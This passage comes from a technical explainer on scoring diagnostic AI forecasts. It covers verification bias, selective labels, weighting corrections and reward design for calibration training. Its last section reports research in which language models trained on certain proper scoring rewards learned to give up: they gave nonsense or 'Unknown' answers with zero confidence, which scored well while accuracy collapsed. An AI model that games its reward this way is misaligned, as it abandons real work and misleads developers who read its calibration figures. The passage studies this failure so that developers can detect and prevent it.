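The weighted count has 60 diagnoses among 1,000 patients, which is the correct 6%. An agent that forecast 0.06 for everyone gets a weighted Brier score of (60 × 0.94² + 940 × 0.06²) / 1,000 = 0.0564, the same as if nobody had left. Dropping the 245 patients would leave 50 diagnoses among 755, and forecasting 6.6% for everyone would score best. If they were counted as free of cancer, the best forecast would be 5%.

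The weights work only if patients who left had the same risk as similar patients who stayed. If people with worrying symptoms go to a cancer centre in another city, the remaining patients don't represent them. The evaluators can calculate separate weights for groups with different symptoms, but they can't correct for unrecorded differences. A patient who dies of a heart attack on day 40 without a cancer diagnosis needs no such correction, because the evaluators know that the patient wasn't diagnosed with cancer by day 90.

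### Scoring an early forecast against a later one

Evaluators who can't wait a year may want to score the first forecast against one made after the main tests. The later forecast is usually better informed, as it was in Decision2Care's work-ups.

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a general version of this idea called proxy scoring, in which a probability replaces the outcome in an ordinary proper score. Suppose an agent gives each of ten patients a 10% chance of embolism. After a scan, the forecast is 45% for two of them and 1.25% for the other eight, which averages 10%. The average squared difference between the early and later forecasts is smallest if the early forecast was 10%, so the agent scores best by reporting its true estimate. This holds whenever the later forecasts are right on average. If they average 15% when the true risk is 10%, the early forecast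 that scores best is 15%.

Scoring an agent's early forecast against its own later one mostly measures consistency. An agent that never considers dissection might give it a probability of 0.001 both before and after the tests, and would get a perfect score even if the patient had one. An agent trained on this score could learn to repeat its first forecast whatever the scan shows. The later forecast can also be worse, as in the cases where an imaging report made Decision2Care confident of a wrong diagnosis. This score would have penalized it for being less confident of that diagnosis earlier.

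It is better to take the later forecast from someone else, such as a clinician who has seen the results but not the agent's numbers. Proxy scoring typically averages several forecasters' probabilities and moves the average somewhat towards 0 or 1. Past data suggest the result is close to right on average. Either way, evaluators should label the score as provisional and replace it when the confirmed diagnosis arrives. They can then check how well the provisional scores predicted the final ones.

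### Agents that change before the answers arrive

If developers release a new version of an agent every three months and cancer forecasts can only be scored after a year, the first full set of results will be for a version that is four releases old. Those results still provide some evidence about the method, but a hospital can't use them to decide whether to trust the current version.

Developers can run the new version on old patients whose diagnoses are now known, using the stored copy of what the agent could read at the lock. Decision2Care's logs allow this for every decision, because they record enough to rebuild the chart as it stood and ask the question again. The developers must keep those patients' later records out of the new version's training data, or that version may have been trained on the answers. An old chart contains only the tests that doctors ordered at the time, so this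 method works better for a first forecast than for a whole work-up.

Delay can also distort training. Suppose the true risk of cancer is 10%, and doctors confirm 60% of cancers at an even rate over the first 90 days. Developers then retrain the agent on everyone who arrived in the last 90 days, treating patients without a diagnosis as healthy. The average patient arrived only 45 days ago, so only about 3% of patients will count as having cancer, and the agent will learn to forecast about 3%. Training only on patients who have reached the horizon avoids this, but means using older data.

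Evaluators should compare two versions at the same number of days after the lock. Otherwise, the newer version's patients will have had less time to get a diagnosis, and a well-calibrated 10% forecast will look more like an overestimate for them than for the older version's patients. Heart attacks and embolisms are usually confirmed or ruled out within days, so evaluators can use them to spot a bad update early, but good results on those diseases don't show that the new version is better at finding cancer.

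## Patients whose diagnosis is never confirmed

A woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and an agent gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 0.05. Two hours later she feels better, and the doctor decides she doesn't need a CT scan and sends her home. A small clot may have caused the breathlessness and then dissolved. Longer follow-up would help with a slow-growing cancer, but it won't show whether she had a clot.

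Patients miss the decisive test for other reasons too. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of prostate cancer in which 145 of 1,000 men qualified for an ultrasound and biopsy, but 54 of the 145 never had them, for unknown reasons. Sometimes the test is impossible, as when a PET scan shows no sign that a cancer of the oesophagus has spread and the surgeon has nowhere to aim a biopsy needle. Sometimes doctors think the test would do more harm than good. De Groot and colleagues say it is now considered unethical to use angiography, an invasive way of imaging the blood vessels, to look for an embolism in low-risk patients, such as those with few clinical signs and a negative D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolved clot.

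Doctors test the patients they are worried about, so an agent's score on those patients can be very different from its score on all patients. If doctors chose whom to test at random, the missing diagnoses would only make the sample smaller.

### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when patients with a confirmed diagnosis differ systematically from patients without one. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978 that a test can look better than it is if researchers study too narrow a range of patients or don't keep the reading of the test separate from the final diagnosis. They thought avoiding these problems might have prevented early optimism about two tests that later disappointed doctors, one of them the carcinoembryonic antigen test. Statisticians usually cite a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes for the term "verification bias" and for the first widely used correction.

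In partial verification, only some patients get the reference standard. In differential verification, the rest get a different one, usually weaker. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives an example from PIOPED, a study of lung scans for embolism. Of 131 patients whose lung scan was normal or nearly normal, 57 had angiography. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up that showed no evidence of an embolism.

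Differential verification can change a study's conclusion. De Groot and colleagues re-examined a study of whether doctors can rule out a broken elbow by asking the patient to straighten the arm. The plan was to X-ray patients who couldn't and telephone the others after 7 to 10 days, but 181 patients who could straighten the arm had an X-ray against the protocol. De Groot and colleagues used these patients' results to estimate what X-raying everyone would have shown. By that estimate, the share of patients with a normal test who had no fracture fell below the 97% the test needed to reach.

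Neither reference standard is always better. A pathologist examining an appendix can find a few inflamed cells that would have healed without surgery, and follow-up would count that patient as healthy. De Groot and colleagues point out that a doctor may care more about whether the patient will recover untreated. They recommend reporting results separately for each reference standard. Results under the settlement rule for the 58-year-old with chest pain should also be separated this way, because the rule accepts a scan for some patients and 30 days of follow-up for others.

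### When clinicians scan according to the forecast

In the earlier example of 1,000 breathless patients, the agent gives a probability of 0.30 to 200 patients and 0.05 to the other 800, and both forecasts are right on average. Its Brier score over all 1,000 is 0.080. Suppose clinicians scan 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

| Forecast | Patients | Scanned | Embolisms found | Brier score among the scanned | Weight |
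|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 200 | 180 | 54 | 0.2100 | 1/0.9 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 80 | 4 | 0.0475 | 1/0.1 |

The average Brier score among the 260 scanned patients is (180 × 0.2100 + 80 × 0.0475) / 260 = 0.160, twice the true figure. The score is higher because the scanned group contains a larger share of patients whose outcome is hard to predict, not because the agent made more mistakes.

Inverse-probability weighting fixes this, and it also corrects for patients who leave before the horizon. Each scanned patient counts as 1.11 patients in the high-risk group and as 10 in the low-risk group, which restores the groups to their original sizes of 200 and 800. The weighted score is 0.2 × 0.2100 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.080. Begg and Greenes' method gives the same answer by filling in the missing results. It assumes that 30% of the 20 unscanned high-risk patients and 5% of the 720 unscanned low-risk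 patients had an embolism, which adds 42 cases to the 58 that the scans found.

The agent's calibration looks right even without the weights, since 54 of 180 is 30% and 4 of 80 is 5%. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) reports the same pattern in simulations of a perfectly calibrated model with a true AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC among confirmed cases was 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to have a confirmed outcome, and 0.91 when easy cases were more likely to have one. Calibration stayed correct in both simulations, and weighting brought the AUROC back to 0.84.

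### When clinicians use signs that nobody recorded

Doctors often scan a patient because of something that isn't in the chart, such as how ill the patient looks. Suppose 40 of the 800 patients in the low-risk group have an embolism, and doctors scan 40% of those 40 and 8% of the other 760. They find 16 embolisms and scan about 61 patients who don't have one. The embolism rate among scanned patients is then 21%, so a forecast of 5%, which is correct for the whole group, looks far too low.

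Weighting scanned patients by the forecast can't correct this bias. Clinicians scanned 9.6% of the low-risk group, so each scanned patient counts as 10.4 patients, but the share with an embolism stays at 21% because every scanned patient in the group gets the same weight. In the table, clinicians still scan 90% of the high-risk group, whether or not the patient has an embolism.

| Patients scored | Apparent embolism rate in the low-risk group | Brier score |
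|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with the true diagnosis | 5% | 0.080 |
| Scanned patients only | 21% | 0.204 |
| Scanned patients, weighted by forecast | 21% | 0.194 |
| Everyone, with unscanned patients counted as healthy | 2% | 0.056 |

Training the agent to minimize the weighted score would teach it to forecast 21%. Its true Brier score would then be 0.100, worse than the 0.090 it could get by forecasting the base rate for every patient.

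Counting unscanned patients as healthy has the opposite effect. The scans confirm 16 embolisms among 800 low-risk patients, so the best-scoring forecast is 2%. The agent's score of 0.056 also looks better than it should. This mistake is easy to make with hospital records, because the diagnosis code for embolism is absent both when a scan ruled it out and when the patient was never scanned.

Counting untested patients as negatives can also make an agent unfair. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) uses the term "disparate censorship" for cases where clinicians test some groups of patients less than others. If doctors find 40% of the embolisms in men and 20% of those in women, an agent trained on the records will estimate women's risk at half of men's, even if the true risks are equal. The paper's method estimates a probability for each missing result instead of counting it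 as a negative. In a sepsis task, this reduced the bias without making the model worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

### What the weights assume

Weighting gives the right answer only under two assumptions. The first, which statisticians call "missing at random", is that among patients with the same recorded facts, the decision to test is unrelated to whether they have the disease. Despite the name, doctors can test one kind of patient far more than another without breaking this assumption. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how to evaluate algorithms when a decision-maker may have seen more than the records show. It obtains exact answers only under both assumptions, and a range of possible answers otherwise.

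As de Groot and colleagues note, evaluators can't tell from the data whether testing depended only on recorded facts, because the data don't include the unrecorded ones. But evaluators can arrange for more facts to be recorded. Suppose the clinicians were responding to a grey, sweaty look, which 45% of low-risk patients with an embolism had and 5% of the others did. They scanned 84% of the patients with the look and 4% of those without it, which gives the scan rates above of 40% for patients with an embolism and 8% for the others. If the triage nurse had recorded the look, each scanned patient who had it would count as 1/0.84, or 1.19, patients, and each scanned patient who didn't would count as 1/0.04, or 25. The weighted total would then be correct, at 40 embolisms among 800 patients.

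The weight of 25 makes the estimate very noisy, though. There are 22 embolisms among the low-risk patients without the grey look, and clinicians will scan none of those 22 about 41% of the time. The estimated rate for the low-risk group would average about 2.3% in those cases, but about 8.5% if they scan two.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found this problem in the standard corrections. In one simulated data set, they varied the number of confirmed cases that the test had missed from zero to four. The corrected AUROC ranged from 0.550, which would make the test look almost useless, to 0.852, which would make it look quite good.

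If clinicians never scan a certain kind of patient, weighting the patients they do scan can't make up for it. The simplest solution is to exclude such patients from the score and report the exclusion. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests learning from the experts' agreement instead. If every doctor sends home patients with a negative D-dimer and no other signs, an evaluator could treat these patients as free of embolism. This is reasonable when the agreement comes from expertise, but it hides any mistake that all the doctors make.

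### Bail, heart attacks and thyroid nodules

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name "selective labels". *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) formalized it using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. If an algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, nobody can check whether it was right. The researchers' solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others. They start with the most lenient judges' cases, where most outcomes are known, and let the algorithm pick which of the released defendants to jail until it is as strict as a stricter judge. They then compare the algorithm's failure rate with that judge's. This method needs judges who see similar defendants, and at least one who releases nearly everyone the algorithm would.

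In a 2022 study of heart attacks, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained a model to predict which emergency patients would have a blocked heart artery if doctors tested them. Doctors tested many patients whose predicted risk was low, with little benefit, and left many high-risk patients untested. Those high-risk patients had no test result, so the researchers followed what happened to them next. Many went on to have serious heart problems or die. The researchers also compared shifts whose staff tested more patients with shifts whose staff tested fewer, and the results agreed. With this additional evidence, the researchers could establish that the model had found patients whom doctors had wrongly passed over, which they could not have done from test results alone.

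In a newer study from Obermeyer's group, models failed badly on untested patients. For *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three ECG models to predict which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. The training data came from emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries. Among catheterized patients, the models' AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770. For patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test, the researchers compared the same predictions with major heart problems over the next 30 days. The AUROC was 0.381 to 0.478, worse than random guessing.

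Schubert and colleagues attribute the error to diseases that an ECG can't show. Unstable angina can occur with a normal ECG, so a doctor who orders catheterization for someone with a normal ECG usually has another reason, such as a worrying description of the pain. A normal ECG can therefore be a sign of disease among catheterized patients, and a model trained on them can learn to treat it as one. But a normal ECG indicates lower risk in patients who weren't catheterized, so the model gets their order of risk backwards.

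To test this, they trained more models on 18,909 patients from a hospital in Chongqing who had all undergone angiography. A model trained to recognize heart attacks caused by a fully blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, had an AUROC of 0.709 among the untested American patients. One trained to recognize unstable angina had an AUROC of 0.310. Among the tenth of patients this model scored lowest, 34.3% had a major heart problem within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

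The results fit the explanation well, but the two AUROCs in each comparison use different outcomes, and a major heart problem isn't always a missed blockage. Doctors may have judged some untested patients too frail for catheterization, and such patients could have very abnormal ECGs and die within a month without anyone having missed a diagnosis. The simulations give clearer evidence, because the researchers knew every patient's true condition. In the simulations, weighting by the true probability of testing, including the information hidden from the model, prevented the reversal, while weighting by the ECG alone didn't.

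The problem is common in studies of medical AI. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a 2026 review of methods for judging suspicious thyroid lumps, found that partial verification was the most frequent source of bias. Pathologists can generally confirm the diagnosis only when surgeons remove the lump, so the studies left out patients whose doctors chose to monitor it instead. The review concludes that the AI systems' reported performance is probably overstated.

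### Scanning a random sample

The most reliable remedy is to test a random sample of the patients whose diagnoses would otherwise go unconfirmed. Suppose clinicians scan whomever they choose, and a computer then randomly picks 10% of the remaining patients for a scan. In the example with the unrecorded signs, clinicians do not scan about 723 low-risk patients, 24 of whom have an embolism, and 20 high-risk patients, 6 of whom have one. The random selection adds 74 scans. Each randomly selected patient counts as 10 patients, and each patient the clinicians picked counts as one. On average, the estimated number of embolisms in the low-risk group is 40, with 16 from the clinicians' scans and 24 from the random scans, and the Brier score is 0.080.

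The clinicians' reasons for choosing their patients don't matter, because the computer chooses at random from the rest. But the extra scans will detect only two or three of the 24 missed embolisms in the low-risk group, so the estimated rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. With 10,000 patients and 740 extra scans, the standard error would be about 0.6 points.

Corbin and colleagues propose a version that randomizes the software's advice instead of the patient's test. They simulated a model that advises doctors against blood tests with predictable results. If doctors follow this advice, only the unpredictable tests remain, and the model's apparent AUROC falls by up to 20%, enough to make a hospital scrap a working tool. To correct this, the software withholds its advice at random, for example 5% of the time. The doctor then orders the test as usual, and the result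 counts 20 times. This recovered the true AUROC in their simulations with Stanford patients' records, but they haven't tried it on a ward. The estimates also became noisier as the software withheld its advice less often.

Withholding advice is much easier to defend than ordering a scan no doctor wanted. A CT scan for embolism exposes the patient to radiation, and the injected dye can cause an allergic reaction. The scan may also reveal a tiny clot that would have dissolved by itself, and the patient may then take blood thinners and bleed. The hospital would need approval from an ethics committee, the patient's consent, and money for the scans. If anxious patients agree more readily than others, the scanned patients are no longer a random sample.

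In the example, 4% of the unscanned patients have an embolism, so the 74 extra scans would find about three that clinicians had missed. That would be a good reason to scan more patients anyway. If the risk were 0.5%, it would take 200 scans on average to find one embolism, and it would be hard to argue that the scans benefit the patients. A sensible compromise is to set the highest random scan rates for patients when doctors disagree about whether to scan them and neither choice is clearly worse for them, and much lower rates for everyone else. A hospital that rules out random scans for its lowest-risk patients can still score the others but shouldn't claim that the score covers everyone.

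### Calling the patients instead

A telephone call costs little and carries almost no medical risk, so evaluators can try to reach every patient, as the settlement rule for chest pain requires. But a call can only reveal an embolism that caused further trouble. If calls identify half of the 30 embolisms that clinicians missed, the records will show 28 embolisms in the low-risk group, or 3.5%, and the agent's Brier score will be 0.068. Using these records is more accurate than counting unscanned patients as healthy, but it still favours forecasts that are too low. Some of the embolisms that the calls miss may be small clots that didn't need treatment, in which case an evaluator could reasonably prefer to score forecasts against the results of calls rather than scans.

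Follow-up also fails when the patients nobody can reach differ from the rest. It works best alongside scans of a small random sample of patients, which can show how many embolisms the calls miss.

### Filling in the missing results

Evaluators can estimate the missing results from similar patients instead of collecting more data. De Groot and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which gives each untested patient several plausible results, analyses each completed data set, and combines the answers so that the final result reflects the uncertainty about the missing values. They advise correcting even when few results are missing, because a small but highly selected group can distort the score. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, identifies 48 methods that correct for missing verification.

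A doubly robust estimate combines this approach with weighting. A statistical model first predicts each patient's loss from the recorded facts. The evaluator then takes the difference between actual and predicted loss for each scanned patient, weights it by the inverse of the probability of a scan, and adds it to the predictions:

estimated loss = average of [predicted loss + (scanned / probability of scan) × (actual loss − predicted loss)]

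Here "scanned" is 1 if the patient had a scan and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the scanning probabilities are right, hence the name.

In the earlier example, clinicians scan 10% of the low-risk group, using only the forecast to choose whom to scan, and the true loss in that group is 0.0475. If the statistical model uses an incorrect embolism rate of 8%, it predicts a loss of 0.0745. The scanned patients' actual losses average 0.027 less than predicted, so with the correct weights the correction brings the estimate back to 0.0475. If the evaluator instead believes that clinicians scanned 20%, but the model's predictions are right, the average correction is zero and the estimate is still 0.0475. With both errors, the estimate is 0.061.

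This protects against a mistake in one of the two calculations, but not against signs that nobody recorded. In the case with the 21% rate, the predictions come from scanned patients and are too high, and the weights don't account for the grey, sweaty look, so the estimate stays at 0.194. Evaluators also shouldn't use the agent's own forecasts to fill in missing results. If they did, an agent could give a probability of zero to every patient it expected clinicians to send home, and those forecasts would be scored as perfect.

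### Reporting a range

When evaluators don't know how clinicians chose whom to scan, they can work out the best and worst scores that fit the data. In the same example, the agent's Brier score is 0.056 if no unscanned patient had an embolism and 0.715 if all of them did. The true score must lie in this range, but the range is too wide to be useful.

The range of possible scores narrows a great deal if the evaluators assume that, among patients with the same forecast, clinicians were at least as likely to scan those with an embolism as those without. The embolism rate in the low-risk group is then between 2% and 21%, and the score is between 0.056 and 0.194. The assumption seems safe for doctors who are trying to find embolisms, but it would fail if they left out patients too ill to move to the scanner.

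Even within the narrower range, the agent's Brier score could be anywhere from 0.005 worse to 0.012 better than that of a constant 10% forecast, depending on the true rates. Evaluators can learn more by asking how strongly the clinicians favoured patients with an embolism. The table assumes that the 30% rate in the high-risk group is correct.

| How many times likelier clinicians were to scan a low-risk patient with an embolism | Embolism rate in the low-risk group | Brier score |
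|---|---|---|
| 1 (the assumption behind the weights) | 20.8% | 0.194 |
| 2 | 11.6% | 0.128 |
| 5 (the truth in this example) | 5.0% | 0.080 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.063 |
| 12.9 (they found every one) | 2.0% | 0.058 |

The data fit every row equally well, so someone has to judge which rows are plausible. A small random sample of scans would rule some of them out.

A randomized trial can also narrow the range. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials in which some people make decisions with an AI system's advice and others without it. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns patients at low risk of embolism to doctors with or without the agent's advice. Doctors without it confirm an embolism in 2% of their patients and rule one out in 8%, so the true rate is between 2% and 92%. Doctors with it confirm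 one in 1.5% and rule one out in 30%, so the range is 1.5% to 70%. Because the assignment was random, the true rate should be about the same in both groups, so it must lie between 2% and 70%. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that, for yes/no decisions, narrowing bounds of this kind requires further assumptions about how the people decide.

### Scoring against other forecasters

When nobody can confirm the diagnosis, evaluators could compare the agent's forecast with forecasts from others who saw the same patient. Rewarding simple agreement is a bad idea, because two agents that call every patient low-risk will always agree. Peer prediction methods reward only the agreement that comes from information about the patient.

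One version of the reward is the rate at which two agents agree about the same patient minus the rate at which they agree about different patients. If both agents call everyone low-risk, both rates are 100% and the reward is 0. If both label the same 200 of 1,000 patients high-risk and the rest low-risk, they agree about every patient. One agent's label for a random patient matches the other's label for a different random patient about 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time, so the reward is about 32%.

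The two agents would get the same 32% if they had both copied the triage nurse's "possible PE" and ignored everything else. Peer prediction can show that they share information, but not that the information is about embolism. Language models trained on similar text are likely to share mistakes, as the jury in Rouillard and colleagues' study did, so the method is least trustworthy for comparing such models with one another.

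Peer prediction can also penalize an agent for knowing more than the others. Suppose one agent notices a sign that its peer misses, and correctly moves 20 patients from low-risk to high-risk. Agreement about the same patient falls to 98% and agreement about different patients to 66.8%, so the agent's reward falls to 31.2%. Proxy scoring, which uses other forecasters' probabilities in place of the diagnosis, has the same weakness. If every other forecaster gives these 20 patients a 5% probability, an agent that correctly gives them 30% is scored as if it were wrong.

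Experts who have read the whole record are better judges than other agents working from the same early information as the forecaster. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such experts for forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from seeing whether the patient would have recovered. It applies standard measures to patients whose outcome is certain and compares the forecasts for the others with the experts' guesses. Evaluators of diagnostic forecasts could likewise publish one score for patients with a confirmed diagnosis and another based on expert opinion, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on guesswork.

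## Gaming the score when it is used as a training reward

A proper scoring rule guarantees that honest reports minimize an agent's expected loss only if someone else chooses the question and the report doesn't affect the answer.

Developers can also use the score to train the agent by reinforcement learning. The agent writes several responses to each case, a formula gives each response a reward, and the training algorithm makes the higher-rewarded responses more likely. If an odd kind of response gets a higher reward than a sensible one and the agent happens to produce it, training will make it common, even if nobody intended that.

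### Being wrong on purpose

Researchers often train a model to write one answer in free text and state its confidence that the answer is right. The model then chooses both what it forecasts and the probability.

Suppose an agent's best diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. If the agent names it and reports a confidence of 0.60, its expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it instead says that a woman has prostate cancer and reports a confidence of 0, its loss is 0. The agent reports its confidence honestly in both cases, as the rule is designed to encourage, but the useless answer gets the better score.

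Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for being right. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the agent reports a confidence of q, the reward is

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

An agent that reports its true chance p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the agent does best by naming the most likely diagnosis and reporting its true chance. The 60% diagnosis now earns 0.36 on average, and the nonsense answer still earns zero.

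The test of RLCR used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the necessary paragraphs were missing, so the model could not always know the answer. Training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.46 after training for correctness and 0.21 after RLCR, so the improvement carried over only in part.

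Under RLCR's squared reward, raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in both cases. RLCR could therefore lead an agent to learn more from patients whose diagnosis is already fairly clear, although the overall accuracy figures don't suggest a large effect.

### How much weight calibration can have

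A developer who wants better calibration might double the Brier term. The expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. In the chest-pain case, the most likely diagnosis was musculoskeletal pain at 0.45, and naming it would give an expected reward of −0.045. The agent would score higher by naming an absurd diagnosis with zero confidence, for a reward of 0. This is a serious flaw for diagnosis, because early in a work-up the best candidate is often less than 50% likely.

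The log score causes trouble even without doubling. If an agent's reward is one point for a right answer, minus the log loss on its confidence whether it is right or wrong, its expected reward from the 60% diagnosis is 0.600 − 0.673 = −0.073. Giving up scores better whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues say this happens because the log score has no maximum loss, and that any proper scoring rule with a maximum loss avoids the problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

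Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, named the problem confidence reward hacking. Working in Singapore, they identified the rewards that prevent it. Call the reward for a right answer at confidence c f(c), and the reward for a wrong one g(c). They require the reward to be proper, and they also require "best effort", meaning that an honest agent's expected reward must rise with its chance of being right. That expected reward is

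E(c) = c f(c) + (1 − c) g(c)

and its slope is

f(c) − g(c) + [c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c)]

The part in square brackets is zero under a proper rule, because slightly changing an honest report can't raise the expected reward. The slope is therefore f(c) − g(c). As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises, so the slope is smallest at a confidence of zero. A developer with a proper reward therefore only needs to check whether, at zero confidence, a right answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one.

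| Reward | Right answer at zero confidence | Wrong answer at zero confidence | Does giving up ever pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | No |
| RLCR | 0 | 0 | No |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| Brier only | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| Correctness and log score | Minus infinity | 0 | Yes |

Rewarding correctness alone passes the check but gives the agent no reason to report an honest confidence. The log score passes if developers give it a small weight and don't allow confidences near zero. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum confidence of 1/202, and found no sign of reward hacking.

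They also connect these rewards to an exam in which a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a student should answer only if at least 75% sure. Every reward that passes the check is a weighted sum of the scores on such exams over different values of t, plus constants that don't favour wrong answers. RLCR gives threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t). A developer more worried about confident errors can put extra weight on the high thresholds without giving the model an incentive to answer with nonsense.

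### Models that learned to give up

To test whether models learn the trick, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller model than the one in the RLCR experiments. They used two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA, a set of reading questions. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy, then calibration error.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA, some paragraphs removed | HotpotQA |
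|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4%, 0.32 | 42.4%, 0.57 | 42.0%, 0.55 | 65.7%, 0.33 |
| RLCR | 66.8%, 0.02 | 40.6%, 0.05 | 41.7%, 0.06 | 65.0%, 0.12 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 67.1%, 0.04 | 0.02%, 0.005 | 28.6%, 0.04 | 65.1%, 0.11 |
| Brier only | 0.01%, 0.005 | 0.01%, 0.005 | 0.00%, 0.005 | 0.00%, 0.006 |

With only a Brier reward, the model was almost never right on any of the four sets, but its calibration error was close to zero. Training on the log score alone had the same result. The remaining calibration error of 0.005 is mostly due to the software, which converted a stated confidence of 0 into 0.5/101. Some of the answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

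Publishing a proper score next to the calibration error would not have exposed the models that gave up. Their Brier scores were about 0.0001, while the RLCR model scored 0.22 on DeepMath, and lower is better. When an agent chooses its own answer, evaluators have to publish accuracy as well.

The doubled Brier reward wiped out accuracy on DeepMath and reduced it on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, where the hardest questions suffered most. When the model had every paragraph it needed, its accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 62.7% after training for correctness alone. When both relevant paragraphs were missing, its accuracy was 9.6%, compared with 21.0%.

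A developer could easily miss this. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 27.9% of the time on these questions and had a calibration error of 0.53. After training with the doubled reward, its accuracy was 28.6% and its calibration error was 0.04, which looks like better calibration with no loss of accuracy. The loss is visible only when compared with the same model trained for correctness alone, which reached 42.0%. Training this second model is a good test for hacking, but it requires another training run. Developers should also compare the two models separately on easy and hard cases.

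Doubling the Brier term made almost no difference on the hardest third of BigMath, where the model was right only about 32% of the time. The model started out worst on DeepMath, at 16%, so giving up may have been a good way to increase its reward there from the beginning. Tan and colleagues leave when hacking occurs to future work.

Qwen 3 4B, a newer model, didn't collapse on DeepMath under the doubled reward and got 69.1% right. But on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, its accuracy was 37.0%, compared with 43.7% after training for correctness. It declined to answer 29.2% of the questions, compared with 2.8% after training for correctness and 12.5% with RLCR, based on a second model's classification of the answers.

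Some of those refusals were sensible because the facts were missing. A hospital may likewise prefer "I don't know" to a weak guess. The exam lets developers reward that explicitly by choosing the threshold below which the agent should leave a blank, whereas the doubled Brier reward fixes the threshold at one half.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee good training either. One reward that passes gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which penalizes confident errors heavily. On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 reached 26.4% accuracy with this reward, compared with 42.4% when trained for correctness, possibly because the reward increases very little as the model gets better at hard problems. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 under RLCR.

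The training algorithm can also stop a proper reward from favoring honest probabilities. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same question, then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. This changes how much different outcomes count, much as dividing by the base-rate forecaster's loss makes a skill score improper. Tan and colleagues omitted the division because earlier work had found that it biases confidence.

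### Training on a whole differential

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to several answers at once. The model lists three different diagnoses with a confidence for each, and the reward is

number of correct diagnoses − average squared error of the three confidences

A diagnosis with a chance p of being correct adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward. This amount rises with p from zero, so a nonsense entry with no chance of being correct adds nothing. A separate format reward stops the model from listing the same disease three times.

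They trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 synthetic patient cases from DDXPlus. The correct answer for each case is a list of conditions that are plausible given the symptoms, not a confirmed diagnosis. A confidence of 0.40 in tuberculosis therefore means a 40% chance that tuberculosis is on that list. Good calibration on these cases doesn't show that 40% of patients given that confidence would have tuberculosis.

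| Training | Correct diagnoses among three answers | First answer correct | Calibration error, first answer | Brier score, first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.62 | 50% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| One answer, RLCR | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.79 | 42% | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Three answers, RLCR | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The researchers ran the one-answer models three times to get three answers, which were often duplicates. Models trained to give three answers found more of the reference list, but their first answers were worse. The RLCR version used 510 tokens (word fragments) on average instead of 1,378. When asked for three diagnoses, the one-answer RLCR model averaged only 0.49 correct.

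RLCR cut the calibration error of the one-answer model from 0.34 to 0.02, but the model's Brier score was 0.24, barely better than a constant forecast would get. A forecaster who gave every first answer a confidence of 0.55 would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.2475. The model's confidence therefore matched its overall accuracy but did very little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

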